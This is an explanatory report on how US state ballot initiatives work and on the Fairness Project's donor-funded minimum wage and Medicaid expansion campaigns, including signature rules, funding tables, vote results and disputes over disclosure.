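# Donor-funded multistate ballot programs on Medicaid expansion, the minimum wage and cannabis, and their lessons for AI safety measures

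## What is a multistate ballot program, and how does a measure reach the voters?

A multistate ballot program is a repeated effort by the same organisation or donors to pass similar laws by popular vote in several American states, mostly where the legislature will not pass them. In Missouri, a typical setting, the Republican-controlled legislature repeatedly declined through the 2010s to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In August 2020 voters added the expansion to the state constitution. Legislators then threatened not to fund it, and the Missouri Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it had to go ahead, according to the *Ballot Measures FAQ* from the Fairness Project, a national organisation that funds and advises such campaigns.

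Missouri's case is not unusual. The Center for Work & Democracy at Arizona State University gathered data on 15 years of state initiatives and found that voters had raised minimum wages and expanded Medicaid in states of every partisan leaning. The center clearly likes these policies, and its claim that voters "consistently" support such measures is a bit strong. Voters in Republican South Dakota allowed medical marijuana in 2020 but turned down recreational marijuana in both 2022 and 2024, as ABC News' *South Dakota has rejected an abortion rights measure* recounts. Still, a state's voters will approve some policies that its legislators won't pass, and ballot programs exist to exploit that gap. AI is now a subject of ballot measures too. Voters in 39 states decided 146 statewide measures in November 2026, and KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) lists data centers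 and AI among the subjects.

### Where citizens can propose laws

The US Constitution does not provide for ballot measures, and there is no national initiative process. Anyone who wants to pass a law by popular vote has to do so state by state, under each state's rules.

A ballot initiative is a proposed law that citizens put to a popular vote by collecting enough voter signatures. South Dakota was the first state to adopt the process, in 1898, according to Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American elections. Initiated statutes, which make ordinary law, are allowed in 21 states, and initiated constitutional amendments in 18. Fifteen states allow both, so 24 allow at least one kind, according to the table in Ballotpedia's *Number of signatures required for ballot initiatives*. A policy campaign can use the process in only 22 of them, because Mississippi's has been unusable since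 a 2021 court ruling on a signature rule described below, and Illinois limits initiatives to the structure and procedure of its legislature.

Texas, New York, Pennsylvania, Georgia, North Carolina and New Jersey have no statewide initiative. Their only statewide measures are referred measures, which the legislature places on the ballot. Texas voters rejected a proposal to create an initiative process in 1914, by 51.71% to 48.29%. The Movement Advancement Project (2025), a research group, counts 19 states where an initiative can go to the voters without first passing through the legislature, with 37% of the country's eligible voters. A program that won in all 19 would still leave most Americans under their old state law.

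### Drafting the text

The drafters' main decision is whether to propose a statute or a constitutional amendment. In many states the legislature can amend or repeal an initiated statute like any other law, but it cannot undo an initiated amendment without going back to the voters. Organizers facing a hostile legislature therefore tend to prefer an amendment, as in Missouri.

A constitutional amendment usually requires more signatures than a statute. North Dakota requires 31,164 instead of 15,582, and California 874,641 instead of 546,651. Alaska, Idaho, Maine, Utah, Washington and Wyoming allow only initiated statutes, while Florida allows only initiated amendments. A few states also limit legislators' power to change initiated statutes. *Direct Democracy in the States* (Boldt, 2023), a survey of state law, explains that Arizona's legislators need a three-quarters vote in each house to change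 an initiative that voters have passed. California's legislators need the voters' consent unless the initiative lets them amend it.

Proposing a constitutional amendment instead of a statute can also give opponents a way to fight a measure without attacking its policy. In November 2026 North Dakotans rejected an amendment guaranteeing free school meals by 2,889 votes out of more than 235,000. The governor and other opponents said they did not object to feeding children, but to writing a permanent spending mandate into the constitution, according to IBTimes UK's *North Dakota Rejects Universal Free School Meals*. It is unclear whether a statute would have passed.

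Many states also have a single-subject rule, which limits each initiative to one topic. Opponents can challenge a long regulatory initiative in court by arguing that it covers more than one.

### Official title and summary

The sponsors file their text with a state official, who in many states writes the words that voters will see on the ballot. In California, that official is the attorney general. Under *Elections Code section 9001* (Public.Law), the sponsors there pay a $2,000 fee, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies within two years. In Alaska, the lieutenant governor writes a title of at most 25 words. In Arizona, the secretary of state drafts up to 50 words and the attorney general approves them.

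All of these officials are elected politicians who may dislike the measure. Courts offer some protection. Boldt cites a 2021 case in which the Alaska Supreme Court found a lieutenant governor's summary misleading because it suggested an answer to a question about implementation that the initiative had left open. Some states also publish a fiscal impact statement, an official estimate of the measure's effect on state finances.

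### Signatures and verification

Qualification is the stage at which a campaign gathers signatures and meets the legal conditions for putting its measure on the ballot. States set the required number of signatures as a share of an earlier count, most often the votes cast for governor. For a constitutional amendment, the requirement ranges from 1.4% of registered voters in Massachusetts to 10% in Nebraska.

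In California, sponsors have 180 days from the date of the official title and summary to collect signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot measures*. County officials then check all the signatures or a random sample, and discard those from people who are not registered or who signed twice. One campaign for a statute submitted over 918,000 signatures, and Ballotpedia gives an average validity rate of 78.7%, which means roughly 722,000 were valid. It needed 546,651. With the same validity rate and no margin for error, a campaign would have to collect about 695,000 signatures, or nearly 3,900 a day for six months. Volunteers rarely manage this, so campaigns rely mostly on paid circulators, whom states have had to allow since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Meyer v. Grant* (1988).

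In 17 states, a campaign must collect signatures from many parts of the state as well as reach the required total. This is called a signature distribution requirement. Arkansas requires a minimum number of signatures from each of 50 of its 75 counties, and Colorado requires amendment petitions to be signed by 2% of the registered voters in each of its 35 state senate districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Signature distribution requirements for ballot initiatives*. Supporters argue that these rules give rural voters a say. The rules also prevent a campaign from collecting all its signatures in the largest city, and in Colorado a petition for an amendment can fail because it falls short in a single district.

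Mississippi's version is the extreme case. No more than one-fifth of the required signatures may come from any one congressional district, which made sense when the state had five districts. It has had four since 2001, so if the rule is read literally, a petition can reach at most four-fifths of the required number. Initiatives still went to the voters for years afterwards, until the state supreme court ruled six to three in May 2021 that no petition could comply, which ended the process in practice.

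The table gives the 2025–26 requirements in six states.

| State | Signatures, statute | Signatures, amendment | Where amendment signatures must come from | Vote needed for an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 72,563 | 90,704 | 50 of 75 counties | Simple majority |
| California | 546,651 | 874,641 | Anywhere | Simple majority |
| Florida | Not available | 880,062 | 14 of 28 congressional districts | 60% |
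| Missouri | 106,384 or more | 170,215 or more | 6 of 8 congressional districts | Simple majority |
| Nebraska | 88,787 | 126,838 | 38 of 93 counties | Majority, with a floor of 35% of the total vote |
| North Dakota | 15,582 | 31,164 | Anywhere | Simple majority |

### Legislatures and courts before the vote

After verification, a direct initiative goes to the ballot, while an indirect initiative goes first to the legislature and reaches voters only if legislators don't adopt it. Ohio's initiated statutes are indirect, so sponsors collect 124,046 signatures to put a proposal before the legislature and another 124,046 to put it on the ballot. Nine states have some form of indirect initiative. Ballotpedia reports that of the 40 indirect initiatives that reached legislatures between 2018 and 2025, legislators adopted ten, voters approved 17 and voters rejected 13.

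In some states, sponsors of a direct initiative can also bargain with legislators by offering to withdraw a measure that has already qualified. Ballotpedia's *Proposed state ballot measures that did not appear on the ballot, 2026* notes that sponsors often withdraw measures after reaching a compromise with legislators.

Opponents can sue at almost any point, challenging the signatures, the summary, or the sponsors' compliance with procedure. Arizona is especially hard on sponsors because any person may sue, sponsors must strictly comply with every legal requirement, and the Arizona Supreme Court has kept measures off the ballot for falling short. A campaign can spend its whole signature budget and then have its measure disqualified over a paperwork defect.

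### The campaign, the vote and the aftermath

The campaign that follows is much like any other election campaign, with advertising, canvassing and endorsements, except in how much a donor may give. Federal law caps what a person may give to a candidate for Congress, but in 1981 the US Supreme Court struck down a city's limit on contributions to ballot measure committees, so one donor can pay for nearly an entire ballot measure campaign.

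The passage threshold is the share of votes a measure needs to pass. In most states it is a simple majority of those voting on the question. Florida requires 60% for constitutional amendments, and Arizona requires 60% for measures that approve a tax. Nevada's voters must pass an initiated amendment at two general elections in a row. In Wyoming an initiative needs a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so skipping the question has the same effect as voting no. *Initiative Process 101*, a guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives the example of Wyoming's 1996 election, in which 215,844 people voted and an initiative would have needed 107,923 yes votes.

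Since 2000, 30 measures in eight states have won more yes votes than no votes but failed because of supermajority requirements, according to Ballotpedia's *List of state ballot measures that failed supermajority requirements*. In November 2026, voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah rejected their legislatures' proposals to introduce 60% thresholds, Edwards reported in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*.

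A winning measure becomes law, and its text can set the effective date. But carrying it out is usually up to the same state government whose refusal to act prompted the petition. Opponents may sue, withhold money or move slowly.

### What turns a series of campaigns into a program

In a one-off campaign, residents form a committee, raise money, hire a signature-gathering firm and a pollster, and disband after election day, so campaigners in the next state have to start from scratch.

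A multistate ballot program reuses work and people from one state's campaign in the next. Its lawyers start with a text that has already survived a court challenge in one state and adapt it to another state's rules. The same few staff members advise each campaign. They use polling from one state to choose which arguments to test in the next, and they rehire signature firms and advertising agencies, knowing what the work should cost. Most importantly, the program keeps its donors, who can commit in advance to funding several states over several elections and can pay for early polling and petitions before a local group has raised any money.

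Programs still need local partners. California, for example, requires the official proponents of an initiative to declare under penalty of perjury that they live in the state. The Fairness Project describes its role as giving funding and technical assistance to local coalitions, and North Dakota's school meals campaign fits that description. A local group, Together for School Meals, led the campaign after the state senate rejected a free meals bill. The campaign reported about $1.5 million in contributions, with the Fairness Project and the National Education Association, a teachers' union, among the biggest donors, but the measure lost.

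### Legal forms and disclosure

The money usually passes through more than one kind of organisation. A 501(c)(4) organisation, a social welfare group under tax law, may spend heavily on ballot measures and does not have to name its donors publicly under federal law. A 527 organisation is a political organisation that must publicly report anyone who gives it $200 or more and anyone it pays $500 or more, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. Some groups that operate only in state politics are exempt. A state ballot measure committee registers with the state where the vote takes place and reports what it raises and spends there.

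When a 501(c)(4) gives to a state committee, the public record tends to show the 501(c)(4)'s name but not its donors. In Utah in 2026, for example, the committee opposing the 60% threshold amendment spent almost $3.2 million, and over half of it came from the Fairness Project, which does not have to disclose its donors, as KPCW's *Utah voters reject Amendment B* (2026) reported. The state's Republican chair argued for the amendment by pointing to the national money. Voters rejected the amendment anyway, but any program run from outside a state should expect the same complaint.

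### The three programs

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid to cover nearly all adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty line. The US Supreme Court made the expansion optional for states in 2012, and many Republican legislatures declined it. The minimum wage measures raise a state's minimum above the federal one. The Fairness Project has backed many of the campaigns on both subjects.

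Marijuana legalization campaigns are older and had different backers. Philanthropists paid for the early ones, starting in the 1990s, and marijuana companies paid for many of the later ones. The campaigns first sought to legalize medical use, then adult use, which means adults can legally possess and buy marijuana without a medical reason. By November 2024, 24 states had legalized adult use through the ballot or their legislatures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *American voters cast ballots on more than 140 measures*. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law throughout.

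## How did the Fairness Project begin, and what did it do on the minimum wage?

The Fairness Project started as a California union's plan to raise wages in other states. In 2014 Dave Regan, president of SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West (SEIU-UHW), an 80,000-member local of the Service Employees International Union, proposed putting minimum wage increases on the ballot in the 24 states that allow initiatives. The local launched the Fairness Project in October 2015 to do this. The first three campaigns were in California, Maine and the District of Columbia, according to *The big 2016 minimum wage push just got a powerful new ally*, a Washington Post story reposted by the Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive advocacy group.

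### Why a California union paid for campaigns elsewhere

Regan thought ballot measures were cheap. He called them "the best value in American politics" and estimated that $25 million would put a question before half the country. He also thought they produced better laws. In a 2014 memo, which Ballotpedia's *The Fairness Project* quotes, he argued that bills get watered down on their way out of committee, while an initiative reaches voters unchanged. He was also worried that most public talk about unions was negative, and said that winning raises for tens of millions of people might change that.

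Some allies also hoped that liberal measures in key states would bring more Democrats to the polls in the 2016 presidential election. Paul Sonn of the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which advises wage campaigns, told the Center for Public Integrity that this prospect attracted some of the political players.

The parent union was less keen. Its headquarters had given nothing by the launch, and Regan was on bad terms with its president. In California, SEIU-UHW and the parent union's state council sponsored rival $15 initiatives, according to Ballotpedia's *California "Fair Wage Act of 2016" $15 Minimum Wage Initiative (2016)*. The legislature then agreed to a $15 wage, and both sides withdrew their initiatives. In Washington, D.C., the mayor signed a $15 law in June 2016. So two of the Fairness Project's first three campaigns succeeded without a public vote, and the organisation counted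 California's law as a win.

Sources differ on the size of the union's first contribution. InfluenceWatch's *The Fairness Project (TFP)*, a critical profile on a site run by a conservative research group, puts it at $5 million, while the Post reported only "a couple million" at the launch. Both could be right. The organisation took in $2.2 million in 2015 and $2.9 million in 2016, about $5 million in total, so the union may have provided nearly all the funding in those first two years.

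### What it does for a campaign

A local coalition publicly sponsors each measure, and the Fairness Project works with it from early on. Kelly Hall, the project's executive director, described this work to NPR in a 2023 report carried by GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. The project surveys voters to see whether the policy has enough support to win. It checks the legal text so that the measure can survive a lawsuit, and in Nebraska in 2022 it helped draft the text. It helps organise signature gathering and later tests which arguments win over the most voters.

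Missouri and Maine show why a local group might want the Fairness Project's help. Kansas City and St. Louis had tried to raise their minimum wages, and Missouri lawmakers overruled them. In 2017 Missouri Jobs with Justice, a labor advocacy group, decided to try a statewide initiative. It asked the Fairness Project for help because, its political director said, his side was still "figuring things out". In Maine, the sponsors of the 2016 measure had raised about $150,000 by the time of the launch. They had hundreds of volunteers but needed help with expensive items such as consultants and software.

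For the 2016 wage campaigns, the organisation built one such tool, a statistical model to find voters likely to fill in the top of the ballot and skip the questions further down, so that campaigners could contact them again. Jonathan Schleifer's *How Minimum Wage Ballot Initiatives Outperformed Trump* reported that only about 1.4% of voters in Colorado and Arizona skipped the wage question, and that in Maine and Washington more people voted on it than for president. Schleifer was the organisation's executive director at the time and had no comparison group, and a pay raise is easier to have an opinion on than most ballot questions, so it's hard to know how much the model contributed.

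The Fairness Project gives some of its money early in a campaign. In Arkansas in 2018, it gave $100,000, nearly all of it for the signature stage, to the only committee registered in support of the measure. According to Ballotpedia, it was the top donor to Maine's wage measure in 2016 and to the Medicaid campaigns in Maine, Nebraska and Utah in 2017 and 2018. NPR's finding that it was rarely the largest donor to the campaigns it worked on therefore seems to understate its role in the early years.

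The Fairness Project also has a say in how campaigns spend the money. It tells prospective partners that "we participate in every major decision", including those on budgets, vendors and messages.

### Revenue and donors

The table gives the organisation's revenue and expenses from its tax filings, which ProPublica's *The Fairness Project* collects.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |
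| 2016 | $2.9 million | $3.8 million |
| 2017 | $7.7 million | $6.2 million |
| 2018 | $6.4 million | $9.9 million |
| 2019 | $3.7 million | $3.5 million |
| 2020 | $6.3 million | $4.0 million |
| 2021 | $5.3 million | $4.9 million |
| 2022 | $4.2 million | $4.6 million |
| 2023 | $13.7 million | $10.7 million |
| 2024 | $33.3 million | $32.8 million |

The total over ten years is about $86 million, and more than half of it came in 2023 and 2024 because of abortion measures. After the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022, the organisation set up a fund for these measures and put over $30 million into them during the 2023–24 election cycle, according to the Fairness Project's *Ballot Measures Ushered in Massive Wins for Abortion Rights and Working Families*. In 2018, when it was working on Medicaid and wages instead, it spent $3.5 million more than it raised and finished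 the year owing $1.9 million more than it owned.

Almost all of the Fairness Project's revenue comes from donations, and its public filings don't name the donors. Some can be identified because nonprofits that make grants must report who received them. InfluenceWatch used such reports to trace two gifts of $500,000 in 2020, from the Black Progressive Action Coalition and the Family Friendly Action Fund, and $250,000 in 2021 from the Demand Justice Initiative. It also found smaller sums from an association of health plans that serve Medicaid patients, which had an obvious interest in the Medicaid campaigns.

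The gifts that InfluenceWatch traced make up about 16% of contributions in 2020, 6% in 2021 and 19% in 2022. The rest has no named source, though the donors were not necessarily trying to hide. SEIU-UHW has continued to fund the organisation, and much of the untraced money could be the union's. The union's director of public affairs, Steve Trossman, has also been president of the organisation's board throughout.

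### The wage measures

The minimum wage was a safe subject to start with. Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma State Question 832, $15 Minimum Wage Initiative (June 2026)* lists 15 statewide increases put to voters between 1998 and 2014, all of which passed. In 2004, Florida voters approved a higher minimum wage with 71% of the vote while also choosing George W. Bush for president. In November 2014, just before the Fairness Project began, four states that usually vote Republican passed increases.

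The table starts with those four. The contribution figures for 2016 and 2018 come from Ballotpedia, and those for Nebraska in 2022 and Alaska in 2024 come from Kindora, a database of nonprofit grants.

| Year | State | Wage (year reached) | Yes vote | Fairness Project contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alaska | $9.75 (2016) | 69.4% | Before its founding |
| 2014 | Arkansas | $8.50 (2017) | 65.9% | Before its founding |
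| 2014 | Nebraska | $9 (2016) | 59.5% | Before its founding |
| 2014 | South Dakota | $8.50 (2015) | 55.1% | Before its founding |
| 2016 | Arizona | $12 (2020) | 58.3% | Nearly $760,000 |
| 2016 | Colorado | $12 (2020) | 55.4% | Over $1.01 million |
| 2016 | Maine | $12 (2020) | 55.5% | $323,000 |
| 2016 | Washington | $13.50 (2020) | 57.4% | Over $400,000 |
| 2018 | Arkansas | $11 (2021) | 68.5% | $100,000 |
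| 2018 | Missouri | $12 (2023) | 62.3% | $285,000 |
| 2020 | Florida | $15 (2026) | 60.8% | None listed |
| 2022 | Nebraska | $15 (2026) | 58.7% | $265,000 |
| 2022 | Nevada (referred measure) | $12 (2024) | 55.2% | None listed |
| 2024 | Alaska | $15 (2027) | 58.0% | $1.43 million |
| 2024 | Missouri | $15 (2026) | 57.6% | Backed it |
| 2024 | California | $18 (2026) | 49.3% (lost) | None listed |
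| 2024 | Massachusetts | $15 for tipped workers (2029) | 35.9% (lost) | None listed |
| 2026 | Oklahoma | $15 (2029) | About 45% (lost) | Not among top donors by end of 2024 |

The Fairness Project backed nine of these measures and all nine passed. The four that passed in 2016 and a city measure in Flagstaff, Arizona, raised pay for about 2.1 million workers, according to NELP's *Minimum Wage a Big Winner on Election Day* (2016). Several of the measures also required paid sick leave. Legislatures later changed some of these laws.

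Its contributions were fairly small. Leaving out Missouri in 2024, they total about $4.6 million, not counting staff time and polling that it paid for directly. The organisation spent $81 million in total over ten years. Even where it was the top donor, it could be one of many. Its $323,000 in Maine was about 14% of what supporters raised, which puts their total at roughly $2.3 million.

Florida's 2020 minimum wage measure was the most impressive win of the period, because it needed 60% of the vote to pass. The Fairness Project doesn't seem to have been involved, as Ballotpedia doesn't list it among the measures the organisation supported.

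Nick Hanauer, a Seattle billionaire who had helped pay for that city's $15 campaign, declined to contribute to the Fairness Project in 2015 and disagreed with its message. He thought campaigns should argue that higher wages help the economy grow, because "complaining about fairness" doesn't sell. Regan replied that focus groups had responded well to fairness. The campaigns in the table don't show which message works better, because no state voted on the same wage with both messages.

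### Why some wage measures lost

Between 1998 and 2022 no statewide wage increase failed. Three of the last five have.

Unlike the measures in the other states, Question 5 in Massachusetts would have raised pay only for tipped workers. Employers there may pay them a lower minimum, which the measure would have raised in steps to the general minimum of $15. Maine's 2016 measure also raised the tipped minimum, but as part of a general increase, and it passed. Ending the lower tipped wage is probably much less popular by itself, though two states are limited evidence.

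California's Proposition 32 lost by 1.4 percentage points in 2024. It would have raised the minimum wage to $18 by 2026, but the minimum was already due to reach $16.50 in 2025, so workers stood to gain about $1.50 an hour at most. Californians also leaned right on that year's propositions generally, according to the Rose Institute (2024), a research centre at Claremont McKenna College. Inflation may have contributed by making voters wary of higher labor costs, as some commentators argue, but prices had also risen in Missouri and Alaska, where 58% of voters in each state approved a $15 minimum on the same day.

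The amount matters as well as the timing. In 1996 Missouri's voters rejected a minimum of $6.75, with automatic increases every year, by 71% to 29%. In 2006, after a decade of inflation, 76% of them approved $6.50. Support then fell as the proposed wage rose, to 62% for $12 in 2018 and 58% for $15 in 2024. Alaska's yes vote dropped by 11 points between its two measures. Arkansas is an exception, with a slightly larger majority for $11 in 2018 than for $8.50 in 2014.

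Oklahoma's State Question 832 would have raised the minimum wage from the federal level of $7.25, where it had been since 2009, to $15 in 2029. Sponsors filed it in October 2023, and the state chamber of commerce and the Oklahoma Farm Bureau sued the next month. The state supreme court ruled for the sponsors in March 2024. They then collected 157,287 valid signatures, more than the 92,263 required, but the state certified the petition on September 5, ten days too late for the November 2024 ballot.

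Governor Kevin Stitt, a Republican, scheduled the vote for the party primaries on June 16, 2026. He said a special election would have cost taxpayers about $1.8 million, according to ABC News' *Oklahoma governor delays vote on minimum wage hike until 2026*. The sponsors had planned a first increase to $9 in 2025, but because of the delay, the first increase would have been to $12 on January 1, 2027, a 66% rise in one day. The ballot title still described the original $9 step and included a warning that the cost to local governments might require new taxes or cuts in services.

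More than 55% of voters, about 348,000 people, voted no, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Writing for a conservative think tank, Carter (2026) reported in *Oklahoma voters reject SQ 832 in decisive vote* that the chamber's president said voters had protected the state's affordability and that a strong labor market was already raising wages. Supporters blamed the primary for the loss. Only about 630,000 people, or 26% of registered voters, voted, according to Traders Union's *Oklahoma minimum wage increase faces ballot setback as voter resistance grows* (2026).

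The supporters might have a point. If turnout had been twice as high, the extra voters would have needed to favor the measure by about 55% to 45% to reverse the result, which is roughly how Colorado and Maine voted in 2016. But Oklahomans approved Medicaid expansion in June 2020, so a measure can pass at a June election.

Money doesn't explain the loss very well either. The campaign had raised $1.34 million by the end of 2024, over half of it from the Tulsa Community Foundation and the philanthropist Lynn Schusterman. The fifth-largest donor had given $15,000, so the Fairness Project can't have given more than that by then. Supporters say that opponents spent over $2 million from undisclosed sources, which would be a real but not overwhelming disadvantage.

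### The win count, through November 2026

After the 2024 elections the Fairness Project reported that it had won 39 campaigns in 20 states since 2016, including nine of 11 in the 2023–24 cycle. Only three of those nine wins were on pay and sick leave (in Alaska, Missouri and Nebraska). Four were on abortion, and two were against proposals to make initiatives harder. The organisation didn't name the two losses in its announcement. One was probably Florida's abortion amendment, which fell short of the required 60% despite the organisation's television ads supporting it.

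The figure of 39 is hard to reproduce. Adding the 2024 wins to Ballotpedia's list for 2016 to 2023 gives about 35, even counting a Los Angeles County measure and a sick leave law that Michigan's legislature passed in place of an initiative. The others may be city votes, such as a 2021 policing measure in Cleveland, and the $15 laws in California and Washington, D.C. Ballotpedia's list also includes three losses: a 2018 Medicaid measure in Montana and two 2022 Arizona measures that the organisation opposed and voters passed. A fair comparison with another group's record depends on knowing what each group counts as a campaign.

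The organisation's list of current campaigns for 2026, in the Fairness Project's *Our Campaigns*, has eight entries and no wage measure:

- In Missouri, it opposed a new abortion ban and a congressional map drawn by Republicans, and supported Amendment 6, which protects the initiative process from the legislature. It won all three.
- In Montana, it supported CI-132, which keeps judicial elections nonpartisan, and CI-133, which protects the initiative process. Both passed, CI-132 with 68%, according to Thomas (2026), in *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*.
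- In Virginia, it supported a right to reproductive freedom, which passed.
- In North Dakota, it supported the free school meals amendment, which lost.
- In Michigan, it campaigned against calling a convention to rewrite the state constitution.

Excluding Michigan, that is six wins and one loss. The defeat of Utah's 60% amendment is a seventh win, bringing the total to 46 when added to the earlier 39. Virginia's redistricting vote in April could make it 47, since the Fairness Project backed the winning side, but in May the organisation condemned a state supreme court decision as a blow to democracy, according to its *News & Media* page.

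Much of this is defensive. In 2021 the Fairness Project announced a $5 million campaign against new restrictions on ballot measures, and in 2026 Hall told NPR that the fight over direct democracy itself was the theme of the year. Seven of the group's nine minimum-wage wins would have failed under the 60% threshold that several legislatures have proposed. Only Arkansas and Missouri, both in 2018, reached it.

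### Out-of-state and undisclosed money

Republican officials often object that national groups use their money to rewrite state law. North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, made this argument for a 60% threshold in 2026, as did Utah's Republican chair. Missouri state representative Mike Henderson also argued in 2023 that voters may not understand what they are voting on and that campaigns can mislead them on purpose. Democrats replied that his own proposal for a 60% threshold was misleading because it opened with a citizens-only voting rule that was already in the constitution.

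The officials are right that the money often comes from elsewhere. Lieb reports in *Voters deliver fresh abortion wins and deal sharp blow to Trump agenda* that national progressive groups led the campaign against Missouri's abortion ban in November 2026 and heavily outspent its supporters. But outsiders' share of the funding varies a lot. The Fairness Project provided about a seventh of the money for Maine's wage measure and more than half for Nebraska's Medicaid measure two years later.

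The organisation answers that it works through local coalitions and that voters decide. Hall also says that politicians who know they can't win try to change the rules. David Kimball, a political scientist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, told NPR that the effort to restrict initiatives looked like "a purely political power play".

This is a reasonable answer to the proposals for higher thresholds, which don't address where money comes from and may even make outside money more important. *Is It Time To Call The Legislature's Bluff?*, by the conservative North Dakota blogger watchingnd, argues that a campaign needing 60% of the vote costs far more, so only rich outside groups could afford one.

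The Fairness Project has a much weaker defence on disclosure. When NPR asked it for a list of funders in 2023, the group's communications director declined and said that unions, foundations and individuals contribute, which is true of nearly every political nonprofit in the country. The law allows this secrecy, but voters can't find out who is paying for a measure.

In November 2025 Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, sued the Fairness Project and several other nonprofits, alleging that they had illegally spent over $10 million in foreign contributions on the state's initiatives between 2022 and 2024. He says the money came from Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, and passed through the nonprofits in violation of a 2022 state law. InfluenceWatch's account of the suit doesn't include how much of the money allegedly went through the Fairness Project.

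On the day Montana's voters approved the two amendments that the Fairness Project supported, about 65% of them also approved I-194, which bars "artificial persons" from contributing to candidates, parties or ballot issues. The term covers nonprofits as well as corporations and unions, according to a news item published alongside Sunrise Movement's *Youth Vote Delivers Historic Victories in Michigan and Nationwide*. The law may not survive, since the US Supreme Court struck down Montana's earlier ban on corporate election spending in 2012. If it survives, the Fairness Project will no longer be able to give money to ballot campaigns there.

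## In what order did Medicaid expansion reach the ballot, and how was each measure designed?

Soon after its first wage campaigns, the Fairness Project turned to Medicaid expansion. Voters in eight states decided on the issue between 2017 and 2022, and seven states approved it. Drafters had fewer choices to make than in a wage measure, because federal law already defined who would get coverage. They mainly had to decide how the state would pay its part of the cost and how to keep officials from adding conditions later.

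### The 2012 ruling and the coverage gap

Congress wrote the Affordable Care Act expecting every state to expand Medicaid, and a state that refused could lose its federal Medicaid funding. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court made the expansion optional by barring the federal government from withholding this money. Nineteen states had still not expanded by January 2017, according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Initiative 427, Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2018)*.

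In states that didn't expand Medicaid, the ruling left some of the poorest adults with neither Medicaid nor tax credits for private insurance. The act offers those credits only to people above the poverty line, because Medicaid was supposed to cover people below it. About 2.6 million people were in this coverage gap as of 2016. Idaho's Medicaid program covered parents only up to half the poverty line and didn't cover adults without children at all, according to Ballotpedia's *Idaho Proposition 2, Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2018)*.

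The federal government paid the full cost of expansion until 2016, and its share then fell in steps to 90% in 2020. It pays a much smaller share for other enrollees, which in Nebraska was just above 52%, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Ground Game for Medicaid Expansion* (2018). At the 90% rate, each dollar Nebraska spent on expansion would bring in nine federal dollars, compared with little more than one for ordinary Medicaid. But the remaining tenth would still cost a small state tens of millions of dollars a year.

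### The eight votes

Organizers in Montana and Ohio tried to put expansion on the ballot in 2014 but didn't collect enough signatures. Maine was the first state to vote on it.

| Date | State | Form | Yes vote | People covered | Source of the state's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2017 | Maine | Statute | 58.9% | 70,000–80,000 | None named |
| November 6, 2018 | Idaho | Statute | 60.6% | 62,000–90,000 | None named |
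| November 6, 2018 | Nebraska | Statute | 53.6% | About 90,000 | None named |
| November 6, 2018 | Utah | Statute | 53.3% | About 150,000 | Sales tax |
| November 6, 2018 | Montana | Statute | 47.3% (lost) | About 100,000, already enrolled | Tobacco tax |
| June 30, 2020 | Oklahoma | Amendment | 50.5% | About 200,000 | None named |
| August 4, 2020 | Missouri | Amendment | 53.3% | About 275,000 | None named |
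| November 8, 2022 | South Dakota | Amendment | 56.2% | About 40,000 | None named |

Maine's percentage comes from the official count of 203,080 to 141,436 in the Maine State Law and Legislative Reference Library's *History and Final Disposition LD 1039 / IB0002*. Ballotpedia's counts for Nebraska, Utah and Montana are certified.

The coverage figures are less reliable. Those for the last three states, and the higher Idaho figure of 90,000, come from The Fairness Project's *Our Ballot Measure Campaigns*, and a campaigning organisation has a reason to prefer large numbers. In 2018, Idaho newspapers put the number at about 62,000. The lower figure probably excludes people just above the poverty line, who could already get tax credits but would now qualify for Medicaid.

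The main opponents were Republican officials and conservative groups, who objected mainly to the cost. Maine's governor, Paul LePage, had vetoed expansion five times. In Nebraska, 11 state senators opposed the initiative along with Americans for Prosperity, a national conservative advocacy group. Idaho's Republican convention passed a resolution against Proposition 2, though the state's outgoing Republican governor endorsed it. Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, said the state couldn't afford its share of the cost, and the Missouri Farm Bureau and Missouri Right to Life also opposed the amendment. South Dakota's governor, Kristi Noem, had long objected to policies like expansion because of the potential cost to the state, according to Axios' *Nonprofit scores with progressive health ballot measures in red states*.

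Few of these opponents spent much. The next table gives the contributions in the first five states.

| State | Supporters raised | Of which Fairness Project | Opponents raised | Largest opposing donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | $2.67 million | $1.05 million | $428,000 | Two individuals, $50,000 each |
| Idaho | $1.78 million | $431,000 | $60,000 | One individual, $15,000 |
| Nebraska | $2.97 million | $1.69 million | Nothing | None |
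| Utah | $3.79 million | $3.54 million | $55,000 | Americans for Prosperity, all of it |
| Montana | $9.83 million | $470,000 | $17.53 million | Altria, $17.27 million |

Opponents raised about 32 times as much in Montana as in the other four states combined because of how Montana's measure proposed to pay for the expansion.

### Maine's statute

Maine's initiative was short because it relied on a federal law for most of its content. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enhance Access to Affordable Health Care* extended coverage to everyone under 65 who qualified under one paragraph of the federal Medicaid statute. It gave the state health department 90 days to submit a plan to the federal government and 180 days to start coverage. It required that new enrollees get at least "the same scope of medical assistance" as an existing group of patients.

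The act didn't specify where the state's share would come from. It required agencies to report any savings after a year, for example on mental health programs and prison health care, and to move those savings into a Medicaid stabilization fund. The fund could help with later costs but provided nothing for the first year.

The legislature's fiscal office estimated the cost of expansion at about $54.5 million a year, while LePage said it was closer to $100 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 2, Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2017)*. The day after the vote, LePage announced that he would not carry out the expansion until the legislature had fully funded it, and he ruled out tax increases. He would probably have resisted a funded measure too, but the lack of funding gave him a respectable reason to refuse. Enrollment began only after court orders and a change of governor.

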